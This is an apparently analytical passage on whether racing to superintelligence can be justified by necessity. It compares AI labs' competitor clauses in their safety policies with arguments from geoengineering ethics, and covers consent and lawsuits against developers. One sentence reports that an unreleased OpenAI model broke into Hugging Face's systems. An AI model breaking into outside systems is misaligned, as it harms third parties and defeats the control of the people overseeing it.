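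A government worried about domination has to decide how bad it would be compared with extinction. *Racing to the Precipice* calls this comparison "enmity". A government that thinks life under a foreign superintelligence would be as bad as no life at all will accept almost any risk to avoid it, while one that thinks it would be bad but survivable should accept much less.

The headline of the second Axios article calls the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather slow down if the other did too, and races only because it can't be sure the other will.

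A small example shows the difference. Suppose a government gives extinction a score of 0, a rival's victory 40, a safe outcome that both countries share 100, and its own victory 120. The chance of extinction is 5% if both countries slow down, 30% if only one races, and 50% if both race and are equally likely to win. The government's average scores are then:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
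| We slow down | 95 | 28 |
| We race | 84 | 40 |

The government should race if the rival does. If the rival slows down, the government should slow down too, because the extra value of winning isn't worth the extra risk of extinction. But if racing against a rival that has slowed down carried a risk of only 10%, it would score 108 instead of 84, and the government would race whatever the rival did.

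The more dangerous superintelligence is, the less sense it makes to race against a country that is willing to stop, and anyone who makes a desperation argument has already conceded that the danger is great. They can still say that the other country isn't willing to stop, but then they have to explain how they know. In a trust dilemma, a government that announces it will never pause gives its rival a good reason to race.

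Katzke and Futerman also point out that a race could lead to war if a country about to lose attacks first. That risk should be weighed alongside loss of control, since an accelerating race creates it even if both countries' systems would have been safe.

The size of the lead matters as well. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, but it also says they have a substantial advantage in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. A country in that position can take time for safety work and still stay ahead, so it can't use the fear of losing to excuse every shortcut. If the lead is only a few months, it leaves little time for safety work, and a government would have to show that the rival is really that close. The American fear of a German atomic bomb in 1942 was reasonable but turned out to be mistaken.

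### Anthropic's promise to pause

Several AI companies have written the argument about rivals into their own safety policies. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined a series of safety levels, each with stricter safeguards for more capable models. This system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrow its ability to make them safe, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

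The policy allowed one narrow exception. In an "extreme emergency", Anthropic might loosen its restrictions if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and AI would help to stop it. Anthropic would first consult governments, and would publish its case as far as possible. The exception comes close to the conditions for a desperation argument because it required a grave and imminent danger and some prospect that the act would help.

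The exception soon became broader, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's commentary for the research organisation GovAI. From the second version of the policy, in October 2024, Anthropic could consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception no longer required a bad actor or an imminent catastrophe. In return, Anthropic promised to invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate the risk.

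Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February. The company now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

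An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out how the company will respond to its competitors. The commitments in it, which are unchanged in version 3.4 (July 2026), depend on whether a model is "highly capable". This roughly means that the model could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or that automated research has doubled the pace of AI progress.

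If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can. It will also try to match any competitor's individual safeguard that is much better than its own and costs no more, but won't necessarily delay to do so.

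These commitments leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic has three close competitors, two careful and one reckless. Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, and its competitors aren't all careful, so neither promise to delay applies. This is also when people are most likely to argue that they must keep going.

The burden of proof has moved too. In the 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause unless it could show an extreme emergency. Now it has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether a scenario applies. Doubt therefore tends to count in favour of going ahead. A desperation argument should permit a risk only while the emergency lasts, but the appendix puts the time limit on caution instead, promising it only while the lead lasts.

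Anthropic has added some protection against abuse of this argument. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it must state whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. If it considers the industry's overall risk high, and goes ahead partly because it would add little to that risk, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

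The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve these reports. When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, must also approve the report. This is better than leaving the decision to the executives who want to launch a product. But reliance on marginal risk doesn't by itself require a review from outside the company. Such a review is required when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for one.

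Since version 3.1, Anthropic has also said explicitly that it may pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so. It delayed a training run in late 2026, which shows that it can act on this option, but it can also decide not to pause.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) added a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

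This clause has a clearer trigger than Anthropic's current policy, because it applies only after a competitor has released something. The last condition also sets a minimum for OpenAI's safeguards, though a low one if the competitor has almost none. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges the company to remove the leadership's power to override the group. The clause sets no date by which OpenAI must restore its earlier safeguards, or even consider restoring them.

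OpenAI may not keep these rules for long. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Google DeepMind was much vaguer. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society only if all relevant organisations used them. It added that the company's own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar rules. The company didn't specify which competitors mattered or how many would have to refuse, and it didn't promise to make an announcement if it relaxed its safeguards for this reason.

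Google DeepMind has since revised its *Frontier Safety Framework*, most recently in version 3.1 (2026). The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the stronger security rules but criticises the new governance section as thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
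|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the looser standard applies | A reckless bad actor threatens an imminent catastrophe | No clear lead, and no strong evidence that all close rivals are careful | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Others don't adopt similar rules |
| Who decides | Anthropic, after consulting governments | Executives, plus board and trust if marginal risk is a major reason | Leadership, after internal advice | Google DeepMind |
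| What the company must disclose | Its case, as far as possible | Comparison with rivals, benefits, efforts to get regulation | The adjustment | Nothing specific |
| When it expires | No date | No date, but a new report every 3–6 months | No date | No date |

All these clauses depend on knowing what competitors are doing. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, another GovAI analysis, found that six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, consider their marginal risk compared with competitors' models. To use the argument credibly, a company has to assess the abilities of a competitor's model and verify that its safeguards are weaker. According to the analysis, companies may lack the information to do this. They can test competitors' released models, but they can't easily inspect another company's office security or unannounced systems.

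One careless company could also lead several others to lower their standards. Suppose a developer releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards. A second company then weakens its own safeguards, reasoning that this would add only one percentage point to the overall risk. A third sees two competitors with weak safeguards and reasons the same way, as do a fourth and a fifth. Together, these four companies have added four percentage points, though none of them thinks it made a meaningful difference.

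### Was Anthropic right to drop the promise?

Anthropic defends the change partly by arguing that the stronger safeguards it once planned may be impossible for a single company, although those it has already adopted were affordable. The research institute RAND has described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible", and thinks such protection would probably require help from the national security services. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

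The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid looking closely at its models and to decide that they hadn't crossed a threshold, because admitting that one had could force the company to stop. Thresholds were hard to judge even without this incentive. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. These results rule out a confident claim that the models are safe, but they don't prove that the models are dangerous.

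Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release models whose risks are unacceptable. They came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it is better to admit this than to retain a promise the company won't honour. They also point out that Anthropic hasn't weakened any existing safeguard.

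Their defence doesn't solve the problem they identify in the old policy. They warn that keeping the promise and its escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. The new policy creates much the same temptation, because a small marginal risk can still justify going ahead when the total risk is high. But Anthropic now has to publish the argument, so others can object.

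Williams and Freund also identify a benefit of pausing that simple marginal reasoning leaves out. If a leading company stopped because its own models were too dangerous, governments and competitors would see that it took the danger seriously enough to lose money. A report calling the risk unacceptable would have much less effect if the company kept selling the product. In the worked example, staying out leaves the rival's risk at 30%. If the careful developer's departure frightened the government into regulating the rival, and this cut the risk to 25%, staying out would be better than joining, even with the smaller amount of haste.

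Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no single company could slow down without help from regulators. If they are right, Anthropic should also be working harder for laws that would slow everyone down, as Williams and Freund argued in early 2026. The legislation Amodei proposed that autumn partly answers this criticism.

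Mowshowitz is more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he treats the change as a matter of trust because Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Defenders can reply that the escape clause was there from the beginning, but Williams and Freund acknowledge that many people took the promise as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

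This loss of trust makes the race harder to stop. The way out of a trust dilemma is for each side to promise to slow down if the others do, and Anthropic's appendix contains roughly that promise. A competitor deciding whether to rely on it will remember that Anthropic withdrew an earlier promise when the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

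## Who may take the risk, and does it matter who caused the emergency?

A developer that joins the race to superintelligence speeds up the race, and may then cite the race's speed as a reason to keep going. Philosophers discussed the same problem earlier in the debate over cooling the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. The rich countries that could most easily do this also emitted much of the carbon dioxide that would make it seem necessary.

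### Preparing for an emergency

In 2006 the climate scientist Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, revived interest in spraying. Crutzen thought that cutting emissions was much the best response to climate change, but called the hope that the world would now do so "a pious wish". Gardiner (2010), in *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, sets out this reasoning in nine steps and calls it the "Arm the Future" argument:

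1. Cutting emissions is by far the best way to deal with climate change.
2. Countries have made little progress on this for about fifteen years.
3. There is little reason to expect better soon.
4. Without rapid progress, people may one day have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering, probably at least fifty years from now.
5. Both are bad options.
6. Geoengineering is less bad.
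7. People who face that choice should therefore choose geoengineering.
8. They won't be able to choose it unless serious research begins soon.
9. Serious research should therefore begin now.

Gardiner accepts that this looks like the right kind of argument, because it starts from a presumption against spraying and gives a weighty reason to override it. But the emergency is decades away, and people preparing for an emergency should ask questions that people in the middle of one can ignore. Someone who sees a child drowning in a pond should pull the child out without first finding out who left the gate open, while someone who expects a child to fall in next year should build a wall.

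A government that fears a climate emergency in fifty years can still try to prevent it. Gardiner suggests that even if it can't cut emissions through regulation, it could pay for a crash programme to develop very cheap clean energy. It could also stockpile solar panels for an emergency or set up a programme for climate refugees. Even if spraying would be better than catastrophe, it doesn't follow that research on spraying is the best preparation.

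Gardiner also doubts that this is the emergency that matters most. We can always imagine a situation in which some terrible policy would be the lesser evil, so we need to know how likely that situation is and whether people in it would have only two options.

Preparing for the emergency could make it more likely, because politicians who expect a cheap remedy have less reason to cut emissions. Suppose that without research there is a 20% chance of an emergency that does 100 units of harm. Research would reduce the harm to 60 units, but the promise of a remedy would raise the chance of an emergency to 40%. The average harm would then rise from 20 units to 24. With these numbers, research reduces the average harm only if the chance of an emergency stays below one in three.

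The effect could also run the other way. Freiman (2022), in *Picking Our Poison*, notes that countries in little danger from climate change might cut their emissions to stop a desperate neighbour from spraying. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger. But Gardiner warns that large research projects tend to continue once they have begun, because people want to justify past spending and new institutions promote the work they exist to do.

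Finally, Gardiner objects to the way such arguments use the word "we". The people failing to cut emissions mostly belong to a different generation from those who will have to decide about spraying. Someone who wrongly puts others in danger owes them more than a dangerous way out. The present generation might owe its successors better options and a large compensation fund, or might have to try the risky remedy on itself first.

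It would owe still more if it let the danger grow because it expected someone else to deal with it. Gardiner imagines a parent who lets a child climb into a pond and then watches as the child starts to drown. The parent is young and close by, but doesn't want muddy shoes, and knows that an old man further away will jump in at the risk of a heart attack. The old man is right to jump, but his rescue doesn't make the parent's behaviour any better, even though the parent told him where the pond was.

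Even someone who makes the right choice in an emergency may suffer for it. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother can save one of her two children from the Nazis only by giving up the other. Gardiner thinks such a choice can mar a person's life even if the person isn't to blame for it. If so, people who needlessly force others to choose between evils do them a wrong beyond whatever harm the choice itself causes.

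### When the people in danger want to act

*The Desperation Argument for Geoengineering* considers a harder case, in which the people in danger themselves want the spraying. It opens with a remark by Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer, that the Maldives could insult the rest of the world and say "we want to stay alive". The islands lie barely above sea level, and their people did very little to cause climate change. Myhrvold asked whether anybody would blame them, clearly expecting the answer to be no.

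Gardiner thinks that neither of two interpretations of this appeal clearly justifies spraying. One treats the appeal as a claim of self-defence. *Geoengineering as Defensive War* (Milgrim, 2026), a dissertation that Gardiner supervised, summarises Gardiner's concerns about it. Self-defence has sharp limits, and harming others must be a last resort. Several nations may also claim to be defending themselves at once, making it unclear which of them others may help. For example, if spraying protected the Maldives but weakened the rains that another poor country needed for its crops, that country might claim a right to shoot down the aircraft.

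The other interpretation relies on consent. Threatened nations that beg a richer country to spray seem to give it permission. But the Maldives can accept a risk only for its own half a million people, and the spraying would affect everyone. A nation may also ask because it has no acceptable choice left. Gardiner calls it "morally horrifying" to push vulnerable people until they feel forced to accept subjugation to those who made them desperate. The subjugation could last a long time, because if the spraying stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would return within years. The islanders would therefore depend on whoever controlled the aircraft.

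Suppose a company poisons a village's well and then offers the villagers an experimental antidote. They may be wise to take it, and a doctor who gives it to them does nothing wrong. But the villagers' consent doesn't excuse the poisoning or entitle the company to set the terms, let alone to test the antidote on the next village. Gardiner likewise separates when geoengineering would be justified from how people are likely to come to use it. He doesn't conclude that it could never be ethical.

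### Forced choices and innocent bystanders

Gardiner has argued that geoengineering might be wrong even if the only alternative were a climate catastrophe that would do more harm. Freiman disagrees, arguing that if the choice really is forced, people should take the less harmful option. The possibility that spraying would have terrible unforeseen effects isn't enough to rule it out, because unchecked warming might have them too. The person who sprays also may not share the blame for the emergency. They may have campaigned for lower emissions for years, lost, and worked on geoengineering only as a backup.

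Freiman is right that, at the moment of choice, refusing to compare two disasters doesn't prevent either of them. But his conclusion applies only if the choice is forced, and most of Gardiner's challenges concern whether it is. Someone who cites Freiman in support of spraying still has to show that nothing better is available. Freiman also mentions the philosopher Eric Mack's view that someone who breaks into a cabin to avoid freezing must later compensate the owner. On such a view, spraying could be right, and the people who benefit from it could still owe a lot of compensation.

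The political philosopher Patrick Taylor Smith thinks rights limit this kind of reasoning. In his blog series *Who May Geoengineer* (2016), he compares two ways of surviving an assassin who comes to your flat. You could shoot at the assassin, miss, and hit a neighbour through the wall. Or you could swap the numbers on the doors, so that the assassin kills the neighbour instead of you. Smith thinks the shot is much easier to defend, because swapping the numbers redirects the threat onto someone innocent. Spraying seems to him more like swapping the numbers, since the cooling that saves an island may also take away another country's rain.

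The comparison isn't exact. The defender doesn't need anyone else to die in either case, since swapping the numbers would work just as well if the neighbour were on holiday, and spraying would protect the island just as well if it caused no droughts. Spraying also creates a new danger instead of sending the flood somewhere else. But Smith has a strong point about who would suffer. The droughts would probably fall mainly on poor countries in Africa and Asia, whose people did little to cause the warming and have done nothing to lose their right to safety. In the second part of *Who May Geoengineer*, he adds that "business as usual will be worse" isn't a good enough reason to violate their basic rights.

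*Who May Geoengineer* (Smith 2021) considers whether a threatened island could plead necessity instead. That plea works best when the interest sacrificed is less important than the one saved, as when a hiker breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard. It may also work when the victim would have died anyway, as in the case of the conjoined twins. Spraying puts lives at risk to save lives, and some of the people it killed would otherwise have lived, so it fits neither description.

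Smith nevertheless thinks that threatened nations may sometimes spray, as a kind of revolution against a world order that leaves them at the mercy of the big emitters. They would have to state their aims publicly and give the nations likely to suffer a part in the decision. They would also have to accept some sacrifice, for example by spraying less and spending more on sea walls. And the revolution would have to make the world order fairer. If it failed, the harm it did to innocent people would be wrong, even if success had been likely.

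This is stricter than the prospect condition, which judges an act by what people could know beforehand. It gives little guidance to someone still deciding, because nobody knows yet whether the act will succeed. It is meant to make those who violate other people's rights bear the moral risk of failure, but they couldn't bear it in any useful sense if failure killed everyone.

Milgrim is more sympathetic to the islanders. He argues that climate change amounts to an unjust war by the high-emitting states, which gives the victims a right to defend themselves, in principle even by spraying, though he admits that they would knowingly be redirecting harm onto others. He denies that the high emitters have the same right. Some politicians defend continued emissions by saying that cuts would wreck the economy and cost lives. Gardiner replies, and Milgrim agrees, that people can't normally plead self-defence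 when they started the aggression, and that less harmful options exist.

### Pleading a race that you speed up

The leading AI companies look more like the high emitters than like the Maldives. They have money, expertise and political influence, and they helped create the competition they cite as a reason to continue.

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed an open letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for widespread cyberattacks using AI. They asked for more government investment and cooperation to protect services such as hospitals and water systems. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* accuses the companies of fighting to weaken or block needed safeguards. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* reports that the consumer group also called the industry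 the real threat.

The companies may be hypocritical, but that doesn't make their warning false. A camper who carelessly starts a forest fire should still call the fire brigade. The companies were asking for defences, which takes much less justification than doing something dangerous. They would need a stronger justification if they cited the threat of cyberattacks as a reason to build more dangerous models.

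Suppose a rival's system would carry a 30% risk of catastrophe if it launched today, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Without new competition, the rival would launch in ten years, when the risk would be about 10%. But when a new developer enters the race, the rival's investors spend more, and the rival is now set to launch in five years, with a risk of about 18%. The new developer expects to finish slightly earlier, with a risk of 15%. It can truthfully say that its system is safer than the rival's, but the risk would have been only about 10% if it had never entered.

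What the developer should do now depends on whether the harm can be reversed. If the rival would slow down again once the pressure eased, stopping is a safer alternative, and the argument fails for that reason alone. But if the rival will launch in five years whatever happens, and only the first launch matters, making the developer stop would punish everyone for the developer's earlier mistake by raising the risk from 15% to 18%.

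Under international law, a state that contributed substantially to an emergency can't plead necessity. One advantage of this rule is that it gives people less reason to create emergencies. Without such a rule, a company has less reason to keep a dangerous race slow, because it knows the race will later excuse it from its own safety rules. The *Model Penal Code*, by contrast, allows someone who carelessly caused an emergency to carry out the rescue, but punishes the earlier carelessness.

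Neither approach fits AI perfectly. There might be no survivors to impose a punishment, and an absolute bar could make matters worse if the developer that helped cause the danger were also the one best able to reduce it. A better rule would let such a developer make its case, but leave the decision to someone who neither helped cause the emergency nor stands to gain from the act. The developer would also owe the public more than an ordinary company does, including money for defences and support for rules that slow all developers down.

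The culprit may be unable to pay that debt in full. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in a November 2026 stock market filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Gardiner's demand for compensation makes sense when the victims survive and the culprit can pay. If neither is likely, the culprit can usefully offer only more effort to prevent the disaster.

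A developer's best reply is that it joined the race late. A company founded today did not start the race and may be too small to affect it. Its founders may even have spent years asking governments to slow the race down, like Freiman's campaigner. It would be unfair to treat them as if they had caused the whole emergency.

Climate change raises the same problem of shared responsibility. Milgrim separates high-emitting states from vulnerable ones, but admits that some countries fit neither group. India is the third-largest emitter, but it emits very little per person and suffers badly from droughts and floods. A new AI company may similarly bear little responsibility for the past while adding more to the danger every year. Anthropic could reasonably call itself a latecomer when former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, but it is now one of the leading companies, and its plans help determine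 how fast the others move.

Arriving late also doesn't entitle a company to take the risk. Smith's imaginary island is less to blame than any AI company, and he still requires it to include the people it might harm. The latecomer's case is strongest if its actions would lower the risk for everyone on Earth, because then no bystander is put in more danger to make someone else safer.

The argument from disease and ageing is weaker in this respect. In a rich country, a healthy ten-year-old has well under a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years. If launching superintelligence today carried a 20% risk of killing everyone, it would expose the child to that risk partly to save people who are dying now. The child would gain a much longer life if the launch succeeded, but could probably get the same gain later at a lower risk.

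### Consent on behalf of everyone

Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery works well for one patient, who can weigh the odds and refuse. But a developer launching superintelligence is more like a surgeon who must operate on everybody in the hospital or nobody. Some are dying, some have a broken wrist, and some are only visiting. Operating might save the most years of life on average, but a visitor could still reasonably object.

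In his response to Bostrom, Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. The omission is easy to miss because people reading about surgery naturally picture a patient who has agreed to it.

It isn't obvious what agreement would mean for eight billion people. Häggström describes a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson identified. If everyone affected by a large project may veto it, almost none can go ahead, and such a rule would have blocked many that have made people healthier and richer. But if they can't veto it, Hansson thinks we shouldn't call the arrangement informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

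If everyone affected by a project can veto it, almost any large project will be blocked. Suppose a new railway affects 1,000 people, and each has only a 1% chance of objecting. The chance that nobody objects is about one in 23,000. If only one person in a million opposed superintelligence, there would still be 8,000 vetoes.

People also cannot ask permission for every tiny risk. Häggström points out that crossing a street could start a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start World War I. Nobody needs humanity's consent to cross the street. The need for consent must therefore grow with the size of the risk.

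Häggström rejects giving everyone a veto over superintelligence, but thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He wants elections in which the risk from AI is a central issue that voters understand. He adds that people deserve a say even if nobody dies, since success would transform their work and the rest of society.

A majority vote would be far better than a decision by a few executives, but it wouldn't solve every problem. No institution can hold a vote of the whole world. Americans make up about 4% of humanity, so even a unanimous American election would leave out nearly everyone at risk. About three in ten people alive are under 18, too young to vote in most countries, and future generations can't vote at all. A majority can also treat a minority unjustly, which is why most democracies protect some rights from ordinary votes. Taxpayers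 who lose a vote can try to reverse the result at the next election, which would be impossible after extinction.

People who are dying could also raise a serious objection to a vote. If the healthy majority chose to wait, some patients would lose their only chance of a cure without having consented to that. But an immediate launch would expose everyone to a new danger, including people who had voted against it. Waiting would add no new danger for the patients, and other research into their diseases could continue.

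Consent also means little if people give it because they have no decent alternative. Gardiner's worry about the Maldives could apply to whole populations. Suppose AI had already put most people out of work, and the companies responsible promised to share the wealth from superintelligence if voters let them build it. Many people would vote yes because they feared poverty, not because they thought the risk was acceptable. A government could get the same result by telling voters that a hostile country was about to build superintelligence first. A vote would count for much only if it came early enough for people to refuse safely.

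Some writers think it is unfair to require people who didn't cause a danger to get everyone's consent before they respond to it. The Breakthrough Institute's *Geoengineering Justice* accepts that rich countries should obtain global consent before they interfere with the climate, but questions whether the same rule should bind poor countries. If that is right, the Maldives has more freedom to act than the United States. The leading AI companies are in the position of the rich countries, so this argument gives them no extra freedom.

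### Asking a court to stop it

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from building more advanced models. The groups are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. According to Athrappully, they want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model.

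Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the groups base their case on a California law against unfair competition. They say the companies have broken this law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems. To show that they were harmed themselves, they say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI. The case doesn't rest directly on a right to consent.

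The complaint objects that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable", which challenges the central premise of the argument from the race. It also quotes the companies' leaders on the danger of their own products. Anyone who makes a desperation argument begins by conceding the danger, and if a judge accepts that concession but rejects the rest, the developer has helped to prove the case against itself.

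Other plaintiffs have asked for less. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that in September Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI replied by pointing to its pause in training and said it wanted safety rules for the whole industry rather than for one company. The judge had not ruled by mid-November. Eight other states want a court to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

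OpenAI's point about fairness also applies to the nonprofits' case, though less strongly, because the nonprofits have sued five companies together. An order against those five wouldn't bind a Chinese developer, and the companies would probably say that it gave China the lead. A Californian judge can't consent to the risk on behalf of humanity either, but can require the companies to produce evidence, hear their opponents, and decide without sharing in the profits.
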